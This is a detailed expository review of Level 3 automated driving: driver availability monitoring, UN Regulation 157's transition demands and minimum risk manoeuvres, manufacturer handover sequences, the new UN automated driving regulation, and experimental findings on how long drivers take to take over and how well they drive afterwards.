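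Another approach is to look at what the person is doing. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, treats a takeover as a switch between two tasks, which is easier when some of the driving can start before the request. A person listening to an audiobook can already be looking at the road, and one with empty hands can reach for the wheel at once. A pooled analysis of earlier experiments supported this. Takeovers were slower after tasks that occupied the eyes, and the delay was greater when people had something to put away first.

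Shi also tested the idea on a track. Participants played Tetris, read a text and typed a summary, or watched a documentary while the car followed another vehicle through a staged traffic jam. At the end of the last stretch, the vehicle in front swerved away, revealing an inflatable car. Participants took over faster after tasks whose mental demands resembled those of driving, and they tended to avoid the obstacle with more time to spare. The type of task did not affect how sharply people braked or steered.

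These results suggest that a camera able to recognise a tablet in someone's hands would give the car useful information that blinking does not. The camera still couldn't establish by itself whether the person can take over. Shi stresses that the method only ranks activities against one another and can't label any of them suitable or unsuitable. Even if watching a film ranks worse than listening to an audiobook, the car would still need to determine whether someone watching the film could take over in the time available.

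### Sleeping, leaving the seat and drinking

Engineers call misuse "reasonably foreseeable" when the manufacturer did not intend it but could have predicted it from how people behave. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a hardware or software fault, includes such misuse in the safety assessment. Hua and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wörle and Metz that lists sleeping, leaving the driver's seat, and driving under the influence as clear examples for Level 3.

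Leaving the seat is easy to detect, and Regulation 157 allows only one second before the car must act. Sleep is harder and can take most of a minute to detect. A drunk person may go undetected altogether because they still blink, move and look at the road. None of the regulation's examples of availability criteria would reliably reveal that they are drunk.

In a 2024 study of people using Level 3 cars on real roads, Schwindt-Drews and colleagues saw two participants change their seating position. Someone who reclines the seat is still present and belted, so the simple sensors don't detect the change. The regulation covers this by requiring the car to monitor whether the person is in an appropriate position to respond. This monitoring again depends largely on the camera.

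The evidence on how often people would sleep is thin. Hua and colleagues report "a 3.38% rate of sleeping" during Level 3 driving and attribute it to Shi and Frey (2021), *Non-Driving-Related Tasks During Level 3 Automated Driving Phases*. In both of that paper's experiments, a driver hidden in the back controlled the car while the participant in front believed it was automated. In the first, participants rode on German motorways and afterwards named three to five things they would do if they owned such a car. In the second, participants brought their own things to do, and the researchers filmed them on a test track.

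Shi's thesis explains the three rates that the experiments produced. The naming rate counts how often people mentioned an activity after the ride. The other two rates cover the filmed participants. The engagement rate is an activity's share of all the occasions on which people did something other than drive, and the duration rate is its share of the total time they spent on such things. The rates can differ greatly for the same activity. Looking outside accounted for 38.89 percent of the occasions but 5.90 percent of the time. About 15 percent of people said they would eat or drink, yet eating and drinking took up less than 1 percent of the time in the filmed drives.

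Hua and colleagues do not say what the 3.38 percent measures. It could be what people said they would do, or how often or how long they slept while being filmed. None of these is the share of Level 3 users who fall asleep on a trip. The figure is also a poor guide to sleep on a long commute in a private car, where no researcher is present and the novelty has worn off.

Some people misuse the system because they wrongly believe that sleeping is allowed, and clear instructions may correct them. Others know the rule and ignore it, or fall asleep without meaning to, so the car needs to monitor them. Video recordings showed that Shi's participants were prone to poor behaviour when the takeover request came, even after a thorough one-to-one briefing.

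### False alarms, missed cases and privacy

A stricter monitor misses fewer sleeping people but disturbs more people who are awake. Hua and colleagues cite findings that drivers may lose trust in a system when it prompts them to monitor the road and they then don't need to act. Someone who is interrupted every few minutes may stop using the system or stop taking its warnings seriously.

The warning stage in Regulation 157 makes false alarms less disruptive. A person who has sat very still while reading can end a false warning by responding to it, without having to drive. This makes it reasonable to set a low threshold for the warning and a higher one for the takeover request, which interrupts whatever the person is doing and may bring a badly prepared driver back to the wheel. Failing to detect that the person cannot take over is much more serious, but it leads to harm only if the person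 has to take over before the system detects the problem, and even then the automatic stop offers some protection. The argument for a low threshold is strongest in a car whose automatic stop leaves it in a live traffic lane.

The camera also films a person's face for as long as the system is on. The car needs only the measurements from the last half-minute to judge whether the person can take over, and section 6 of the regulation does not require the images to be kept. A manufacturer could therefore process them inside the car and delete them immediately. Data protection law determines whether it must. China's industry ministry is consulting until 19 December 2026 on a mandatory standard for vehicle data security. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the draft covers which personal information is necessary and when a company may process data without individual consent.

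Predicting whether a person is ready to take over would require more intrusive data. Heart rate and skin measurements can reveal health information, and recognising activities means recording what people read or watch. Checking that the person is awake requires much less data, and it prevents the most obvious failure, which is being asleep when they need to take over. The case for collecting more is weak until tests on real roads show that the extra data identifies unready people whom a simple camera check would miss.

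## How the car hands back control and what it does if nobody responds

Even when the user appears to be available, the car still has to get that person driving before it reaches its limit. Under UN Regulation 157, the car signals the person to take over, makes the signal more forceful, and stops by itself if nobody does. The first version took effect in January 2021 and covered motorway systems up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulations, a revision in force since 4 January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that the UN's vehicle-rules forum might amend again in June 2026.

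### What makes the car ask

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and defines it as "a logical and intuitive procedure" for transferring the driving task from the system to the human driver. The term therefore covers the whole process, from the first signal until somebody takes over or the automatic stop begins.

Some requests are for planned events, such as reaching the exit where the motorway part of a route ends. The car must ask early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the person doesn't respond. At a steady 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during the minimum ten-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for an automatic stop, takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

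An unplanned event is one that the car could not know about in advance but that is very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, which may leave very little time. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds at that speed. The system must therefore be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane at any operating speed, without relying on the person to avoid the obstacle.

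The car must also issue a takeover request at once if it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer must declare every type of situation that triggers a request, so that the technical service can assess them before approval.

### From the first signal to the automatic stop

A takeover request starts with a visual signal, accompanied by sound, vibration or both. The display must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and add something the person can feel, unless the car is standing still. The car keeps driving during this phase and may slow down, but it should not normally stop.

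As soon as the request begins, the car must also suspend any non-driving activity on its own screens. A film on the central display stops, for example, which removes a distraction and gives the viewer another sign that something has changed. The rule does not cover phones, books or food. A film on a commuter's own tablet can keep playing, and the commuter has to put the tablet down before taking the wheel.

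If the person does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that brings it to a stop. The manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the takeover request, and the person can still take over while the car is braking. Whether ten seconds is enough for a safe takeover depends heavily on what the person was doing and what is happening on the road.

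During the manoeuvre, the hazard lights flash and the warning becomes more urgent, for example with flashing red hands on the display. The system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the person. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not move away until somebody drives it, and the person has to restart the vehicle before using the system again.

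After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait. Severe failures include loss of power, brake failure, sudden loss of tyre pressure, and the breakdown of an essential part of the automation, such as an electronic control unit. A system in this condition may no longer meet all the regulation's requirements, and is required only to aim to make a safe handover possible.

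An imminent collision, which the regulation defines as one the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², also overrides the normal sequence. The car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary and, where appropriate, steering around the danger. It does not have to issue a takeover request first. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving, and it may delay switching off until then. The person on board therefore does not have to perform the manoeuvre, at least when the system has recognised the danger.

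### What counts as taking over

A survey by Kim and colleagues showed that drivers disagree about what happens when they touch the controls. Regulation 157 specifies much of what must happen in the systems it covers.

Turning the wheel overrides the automatic steering if the person applies enough force for long enough. This threshold keeps a knee bumping the wheel from counting as a takeover, and it has to account for whether the person is attentive. Someone who steers while holding the wheel switches the system off.

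Braking harder than the system overrides the automatic speed control, but it switches the system off only if the person is also holding the wheel. Otherwise, the car keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The accelerator works similarly, except that the system does not have to respond to it and must not let it cause a breach of the regulation. Using the indicator also triggers a takeover request.

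The braking rule protects people like the survey respondents who would not have held the wheel after braking. The automation would keep steering and ask them to take over.

The person can also switch the system off with its own control, which needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. The car must ensure that the person is steering when the system goes off. It must not then drop automatically into a lower level of automation that continues to steer or control speed, because the person could believe they have taken over completely while a Level 2 function is still active. Emergency braking and stability control remain on.

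The one important limit on the person's authority is that the system may weaken or ignore an input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. For example, if a user wakes with a start and pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may resist, although the same movement would ordinarily count as a takeover.

### A request in a Mercedes-Benz, a Honda and a BMW

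Hua and colleagues describe the sequence in which the original version of Drive Pilot asks the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz sold that version in Germany for speeds up to 60 km/h. Germany's vehicle approval authority, the KBA, cleared a later version for up to 95 km/h in December 2024. Combining Hua and colleagues' description with the limits in Regulation 157 gives a timed example.

Suppose a commuter is travelling at 60 km/h with a film playing on the car's central screen, and has dozed off without the camera detecting it yet. When the system detects that it can't continue driving, it immediately stops the film and shows messages on the instrument cluster and the central screen. It also turns on red lights on the steering wheel, tightens the seat belt and sounds a chime. The regulation requires a warning that the person can feel, such as a tug from the belt, within four seconds, during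 which the car travels 67 metres.

If nobody responds within ten seconds of the first signal, by which time the car has travelled 167 metres, it turns on its hazard lights and begins to stop in its lane. Braking at the full 4 m/s² would take a little over four seconds and another 35 metres, so the car would be stationary about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the first signal. Gentler braking would take longer. The car also contacts the emergency services, because a person who has not responded to a chime, red lights and a tightening belt may be ill.

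If the commuter wakes after eight seconds, takes the wheel and looks at the road, the system switches off without stopping the car. If they wake after twelve seconds, the car is already braking, but they can still take over.

Honda's and BMW's sequences are less well documented. Hua and colleagues estimated the times in the table for these two makes because neither company had officially stated a figure.

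| System | Maximum speed | Time to respond | Stop if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | About 50 km/h | 5 to 10 seconds (estimate) | Emergency stop, moving to the outermost lane or the shoulder where there is one |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (original version) | 60 km/h in Germany | 10 seconds (stated) | In lane, with hazard lights and an emergency call |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Up to 10 seconds (estimate) | In lane, with hazard lights |

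In the Honda, indicator lights on the steering wheel and around the navigation screen turn orange and blink when the person has to take over. Hua and colleagues report an escalating request with no fixed time limit, triggered by events such as traffic clearing or the weather changing. The lower estimate of five seconds is a guess, and it would be half the minimum in Regulation 157.

In these versions, the Honda was the slowest of the three but the only one that could leave its lane. To show that the system is driving, Mercedes and BMW both used turquoise lights on the steering wheel, while Honda used blue lights around the glovebox. The takeover signals differ more, with red in the Mercedes and blinking orange in the Honda. Someone who changes cars would probably understand either, since both are familiar warning colours and a sound or a belt tug needs no explanation.

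### Sound, light, vibration and a gradual handover

A visual signal alone is a poor way to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests* (Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter, 2017) reports a simulator study of 101 people, who reacted faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests and rated them more useful. These results support the rule in Regulation 157 that a request must never be visual only.

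In the same experiment, sound and vibration were about equally effective whatever the person was doing. The researchers had expected a request to work less well when it used the same sense as the task, such as a sound during a phone call or a visual signal during reading, but they did not find this effect. A driver wearing noise-cancelling headphones could still miss a chime, but the result weakens the case for a car that chooses its type of warning to suit the task. Using two types at once is simpler and also covers the driver wearing headphones.

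However, combining signals has a limited effect. In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people in a simulator takeover requests by sound, by vibration in the seat, or by both. People put their hands on the wheel faster with both signals than with vibration alone, but the combination made no statistically significant difference to when they braked or changed lanes. A stronger signal can apparently speed up the first movement without speeding up the decision about what to do.

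Some of the requests in that experiment came from only the left or right side of the seat, to test whether direction would influence which way people steered around a stationary car. It did not, as almost everyone passed on the left, and most participants had not realised that the signals had a direction. Nobody had told them, so training might change the result, but an ordinary owner is likely to be just as uninformed.

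Staged warnings are meant to give people more time to finish what they are doing. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) found that participants who heard an alert well before the handover looked at the road more and put their other task aside sooner than those who had no early alert. The method suits planned events such as an exit, which the car can announce a minute ahead, but it doesn't help with sudden hazards such as a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

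Hua and colleagues recommend combining visual, audible and tactile signals, continuously telling the person what the system is doing and what is coming, and intensifying the signals in steps. They add that these steps should not annoy or distract the person. People will learn to ignore an early alert if they often don't have to take over after it.

The car can also hand back control in stages. In shared control, the car and the person briefly steer together through the same wheel, and the car reduces its contribution as the person's grows. In an abrupt handover, by contrast, the automation stops steering and the person must immediately supply all the force, perhaps in the middle of a bend. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) built a shared-control mode for a simulator and reported smoother transfers with it in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority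 Mode*.

Regulation 157 allows a limited form of shared control, in which the car gradually withdraws steering support after the system has switched off. For a few seconds, neither the person nor the car is fully in charge, and a person who feels the steering support may think the automation is still driving. This mode confusion is dangerous, so shared control best suits someone who is already watching the road and needs to regain the feel of the car. It does little to help someone who hasn't yet worked out what the traffic is doing.

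### Stopping in a live lane

An automatic stop reduces the risk from a car that nobody is driving, but it creates a new risk for the traffic behind. In a dense jam this risk is small, because everyone is moving slowly and expects to stop. But a traffic-jam system often requests a takeover because the jam is clearing. If the person doesn't respond, the car stops in its lane as the vehicles around it speed up. The system then switches off and leaves the car there, and the person inside may be asleep.

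For this reason, Regulation 157 allows a system to operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, an emergency refuge, the slowest lane or, if nothing better is available, its current lane. BMW's system and the original Drive Pilot operated only up to 60 km/h, so they did not need this ability.

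Changing lanes with an unresponsive person on board is risky too, and the regulation limits when the car may attempt it:

- The change must reduce the risk to the occupants and other road users, given the traffic, the weather and any failures.
- The car normally waits at least three seconds after the manoeuvre begins. It may move earlier if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end, or if it can change lanes as gently as in normal driving.
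- The indicators replace the hazard lights during the change, so that other drivers know where the car is going. The hazard lights come back on afterwards.
- Where the sensors detect nobody behind in an ordinary lane, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range at up to 30 km/h over the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h.

The regulation allows the car to inconvenience other drivers more than in an ordinary lane change. Unless national traffic rules are more specific, the car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 normally. When it moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the gap may shrink to the distance the car covers in half a second instead of a full second. At 80 km/h, that is 11 metres instead of 22. This is sensible if the car would otherwise be stationary in a fast lane, but much less so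 if it could have slowed gently in the inside lane of a jam.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721, goes further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so. Systems that could only stop in their own lane, such as BMW's and the original Drive Pilot, would apparently not qualify. The standard applies only to new vehicle types in its first year and will cover all types from July 2028.

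Even a car that can change lanes may find no good place to stop. A UN group drafting guidance on automated driving discussed this problem in July 2026. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, its members agreed to do further work on cases where the car's choice of stopping place could have contributed to a collision before it moved away. Until they finish that work, the rules are clearer about how the car should reach its stopping place than about the risk of another road user hitting it there.

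### The unanswered request in SAE's Level 3

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan are engineers known for their work on how people supervise automation. Their 2019 article, *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition, and analyses of options for improvement*, argues that SAE's definition of Level 3 leaves unresolved what happens if the fallback-ready user does not respond to a request.

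To be safe, a Level 3 system seems to need an ability that belongs to Level 4. If nobody responds to its request to take over and it does nothing, the car will eventually reach a situation the system can't handle, with nobody in control. But if the system can always bring the car to safety by itself, it no longer needs the person, and SAE would call it Level 4.

SAE's 2021 edition allows for an outcome between these two, in which a Level 3 system performs some of the fallback itself. It also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path when a Level 3 user has failed to respond for a prolonged period. SAE classes this function as separate from the automated driving system, so adding it does not change the level. An in-lane stop like the original Drive Pilot's fits this description well.

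SAE permits a Level 3 system to stop the car automatically but does not require it to, because the scale classifies systems and sets no safety standard. A buyer who knows only that a car is "Level 3" therefore can't tell what it will do if they faint. Under Regulation 157, every approved system must stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The United States has no equivalent federal regulation, as Hua and colleagues note, so what the car does there depends on the manufacturer and on state rules.

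Even under Regulation 157, the fault that triggers a takeover request may also impair the car's ability to stop. If the brakes or the power supply fail while the user is asleep, the request goes unanswered and the stopping manoeuvre may not work as designed. Backup brakes, steering and power make this combination rare, but no rule about the timing of the request can eliminate it, because the car has a fault and the user is not responding.

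### The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway system. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, approved a much broader regulation, which will be Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presented it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is meant for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's type-approval system.

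Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

It covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the text relies less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its "safety case" (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and monitoring of vehicles in use. This approach can cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, but it also makes the outcome depend more on how well an approval authority can judge a manufacturer's argument. Judging whether a company has shown that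 its handover is safe takes considerable expertise, unlike timing whether a car waits ten seconds.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, describes two types of automated driving features under the new rules. An "ADSF-1" needs a fallback user who resumes control when asked, much as at Level 3. The system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. An "ADSF-2" works without a fallback user, like a Level 4 system. The new rules take the same basic approach as Regulation 157 to the question Inagaki and Sheridan raised, requiring the vehicle to deal with an unanswered request itself.

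The drafters changed the fallback requirements as late as June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and argument about them has continued. While the accompanying guidance was being drafted, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to an implication that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE proposed wording that would require features with and without a fallback user to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain.

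More substantial proposals, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, came in September and October from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. Several would add protections from Regulation 157 to the new regulation, which suggests that their sponsors consider the new text too vague about the handover. The car would have to suspend the activities it offers on its own screens, though not music or navigation that a driver could use anyway. It would also have to give a visual signal with sound or vibration, and escalate the warning if the person did not start to re-engage within the expected time.

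Other proposals go beyond Regulation 157 by making shared control a requirement rather than an option. The car would reduce its control gradually as the person took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. The warning would also ease off once the person was re-engaging with time to spare, for example by checking the mirrors, so that it did not distract them.

The sponsors also want a stricter test of whether the person is "suitably engaged". The person would have to be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. Their gaze could move between several areas relevant to driving instead of resting on one. This is closer to how people rebuild their awareness of traffic, since someone who stares straight ahead has not seen what is alongside the car.

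Under the proposal, an ADSF-1 vehicle would have to stop itself instead of handing over control if too little time remained for a safe handover. Regulation 157 gives the person at least ten seconds in most cases, but does not require the car to assess whether that particular person can take over in the time left. Under the proposal, if the car had data showing that its user was slow to respond, it could not hand over an emergency to them just because they were the designated fallback.

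None of these changes has been adopted. The group responsible for the next phase holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

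## How long takeovers take and how well people drive afterwards

Researchers measure three things in a takeover. The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the system reaching its limit. Takeover time is how long the person takes to resume control. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly they drive just afterwards.

Suppose a car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it reaches a blockage in its lane, and the person starts to steer after three seconds. They have four seconds left to change lanes. If they swerve in front of a lorry, the takeover was fast but poor in quality.

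The table shows how far a car travels at a steady speed in some of the times that come up in this research.

| Time | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 108 m |
| 7 seconds | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 seconds | 250 m | 542 m |

### From the first glance to steady driving

Published takeover times differ partly because researchers stop timing at different points. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two main conventions. Some researchers stop timing at the first sign that the person is getting ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second convention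 because the time people need to get into position varies little between situations and may largely reflect a reflex.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) timed several of these points in the same takeovers. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator in Braunschweig. One group drove manually, another monitored the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris on it. Each person faced five motorway situations that called for a takeover. UDV later compared its tired drivers with the distracted drivers in this study. The table gives the results for the Tetris players.

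| Action after the request | Time by which 90 percent had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 seconds |

The takeover time reported for this group depends on which action marks the end of the takeover. They first looked at the road after about four seconds but took up to fifteen seconds to check the mirrors. People who had been monitoring the car were much faster, and 90 percent of them had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds.

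Automation accounts for only part of the delay in the last row. The manual drivers, who heard a warning at the same point, also took time to look at the mirror and the speedometer. The distracted drivers were at most five seconds slower than the manual drivers. But the manual drivers had been following the traffic, so they had less need to check.

Kuehn and colleagues recommend allowing more than eight seconds for a takeover, so that at least 90 percent of drivers can react correctly. That matches the time people took to switch off the automation, but some of them would be driving by then without having looked in a mirror.

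Drivers take even longer to drive steadily again. Hua and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched off and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. A car at 130 km/h covers more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. Hua and colleagues partly attribute the slow recovery to the unpredictable timing of the switch-off, which made people slower to look back at the road. A car that meets UN Regulation 157 normally keeps driving until the person takes over, so the first 10 to 15 seconds would be less dangerous, but the unsteady driving afterwards would still be a problem.

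### Five seconds, seven seconds and no hurry

*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports a much-cited experiment on time budgets from the Technical University of Munich and BMW. The researchers put 49 BMW employees in a simulator that moved with the simulated car. Thirty-two used automation and 17 drove by hand.

The automated car drove at 120 km/h while its user did a visual task on either a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The car issued its takeover request at that moment, either five or seven seconds before it would hit the wreckage. Each person faced only one such emergency, so practice could not improve the results. The manual drivers met the same crash without a warning sound.

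| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

People who had seven seconds to take over waited more than a second longer before acting than people who had five, and used the rest of the extra time for the manoeuvre. Those with five seconds braked more often, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Fewer than half of each group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway some of the drivers who hadn't looked could have hit a car in their blind spot.

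Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in experiments, as Liang and colleagues note, but Gold and colleagues' results give little reason to treat it as safe. With seven seconds, people taking over from automation still reached about three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers in the same situation. Their average peak was lower than the five-second group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were also small, with 28 people in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one after exclusions.

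Many takeovers are less urgent, such as the one before a planned exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines how long people take when nothing critical is happening. It begins with a review of 25 earlier studies, which *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) summarises. The average time budget in those studies was 6.4 seconds and the average takeover time was 3.0 seconds. The mean takeover time rose from 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget.

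Eriksson and Stanton found that people without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over than people under pressure, depending on how engaged they are in another task. They report this in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later article written with Petermeijer and three other colleagues. Adding the extra time to the three-second average gives roughly five to six and a half seconds. That agrees well with the 5.6-second average for non-urgent takeovers in a 2023 study by Dillmann and colleagues, cited by Hua and colleagues.

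Drawing on research on braking, Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how quickly drivers can act from how quickly they see a need to act. In one experiment they cite, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and people took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, so a longer takeover time can mean a safer takeover.

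The main figures from these experiments therefore measure different things. Gold and colleagues measured the average first reaction to an imminent crash. Kuehn and colleagues reported the time by which 90 percent of drivers had acted, which is longer than the typical driver's time, and their automation kept the car safe in the meantime. Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured how long drivers took to steer steadily. A carmaker could accurately quote two, eight or forty seconds from this research, depending on the measure.

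### A formula for the average takeover

Zhang and colleagues combined results from 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Because the studies differed in many ways at once, they used a regression model to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others constant.

The model predicts the natural logarithm of a group's average takeover time by starting from 1.062 and adding the coefficient of every condition that applies. Because the model uses logarithms, each condition multiplies the takeover time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds.

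| Condition | Coefficient | Takeover time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Automation at Level 3 or above | +0.285 | 1.33 |
| Request includes a sound | −0.213 | 0.81 |
| Request includes vibration | −0.180 | 0.84 |
| Person is doing a visual task | +0.098 | 1.10 |
| Person is holding a device | +0.231 | 1.26 |
| Medium urgency (for example, 8 to 15 seconds to a collision) | −0.219 | 0.80 |
| High urgency (for example, 8 seconds or less to a collision) | −0.466 | 0.63 |
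| Person has to allow for other road users | +0.182 | 1.20 |

Take a commuter who is reading on a hand-held tablet in a Level 3 car. The car sounds a request ten seconds before an obstacle, and there is traffic in the next lane. The sum is:

1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 + 0.231 − 0.219 + 0.182 = 1.426

The exponential of 1.426 is 4.16, so the model predicts an average takeover time of about 4.2 seconds. At 130 km/h the car travels 150 metres before the commuter's first input. With the tablet in a dashboard holder, the predicted time would fall to 3.3 seconds and the distance would fall by about 31 metres.

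In the same model, an obstacle that appears at 150 metres, the minimum detection range for 130 km/h under Regulation 157, counts as high urgency. This reduces the predicted takeover time for the commuter reading a tablet to 3.25 seconds. By then the car would have travelled 117 metres, leaving the commuter less than a second to steer around the obstacle.

These predictions are rough because studies with nominally the same conditions still differed considerably. Given that variation, the model estimates that about two-thirds of studies of commuters like this one would report average times between 2.9 and 6.0 seconds. The model leaves out things that could explain the spread, such as how tired people were and how fast the car was going.

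In experiments that compared people with and without a hand-held device, holding the device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Putting down the device and moving the arms to the wheel seems to take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed hand-held tasks if takeovers can be urgent.

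### Traffic, age and practice

Drivers take over more slowly in traffic because they have to look for a gap. Liang and colleagues tabulate a 2016 simulator study by Körber and colleagues that varied the number of vehicles around the car. Young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds with up to ten vehicles per kilometre in each lane, 3.32 seconds with ten to twenty, and 3.52 seconds with more than twenty. Most of the delay came with the first increase, so moderate traffic may make the decision harder even when the car's sensors don't register a jam.

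Age has a surprisingly small effect. In the same study, older drivers took 2.41 seconds in light traffic and 3.41 in heavy traffic, slightly less than young drivers. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, older drivers were slower, averaging 4.33 seconds compared with 3.61 for younger drivers in an unhurried takeover after reading. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age when they compared groups within individual studies. They suggest that older people may compensate for slower reactions by becoming less absorbed in other tasks and by taking over promptly even when they don't have to. Volunteers for simulator studies may also be fitter than other people their age. Research on drivers over 80 is needed.

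People take over much faster with practice. They responded about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several of the conditions being compared, so many of the published averages include people who had already practiced. Those averages probably underestimate how long an owner would take to respond to a first urgent request.

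### Measuring how well people drive

Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and no agreed standard for choosing among them. The most common include the following:

- Minimum time to collision: at any moment, the time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and course. Researchers record the lowest value, and a higher minimum means a wider margin.
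- Peak acceleration, which combines braking, speeding up and sideways movement. As it approaches the grip of the tyres, the car becomes unstable.
- Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A sudden stab at the brakes produces more jerk than firm, steady pressure.
- Lane deviation: how far the car strays from its position in the lane, or how much the steering varies.
- Crashes, which are the clearest sign of failure but too rare in most small experiments to support a comparison.

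The same takeover can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a long minimum time to collision with the obstacle, which looks safe, but the braking also produces a high peak acceleration and may cause the car behind to hit theirs.

*Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used several of these measures to study how mood affects takeovers. Thirty-two students watched film clips meant to make them sad, angry, happy or calm while a simulated car drove them. The car then issued a takeover request four seconds before a hazard such as roadworks or a cyclist. Each student took over four times.

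Mood had no significant effect on how quickly people took over, which averaged under two seconds in every condition. But people in a positive mood drove more smoothly, with lower peak acceleration and less jerk. Peak acceleration averaged 3.95 m/s² in those who felt positive and excited, compared with 6.56 m/s² in those who felt negative and subdued.

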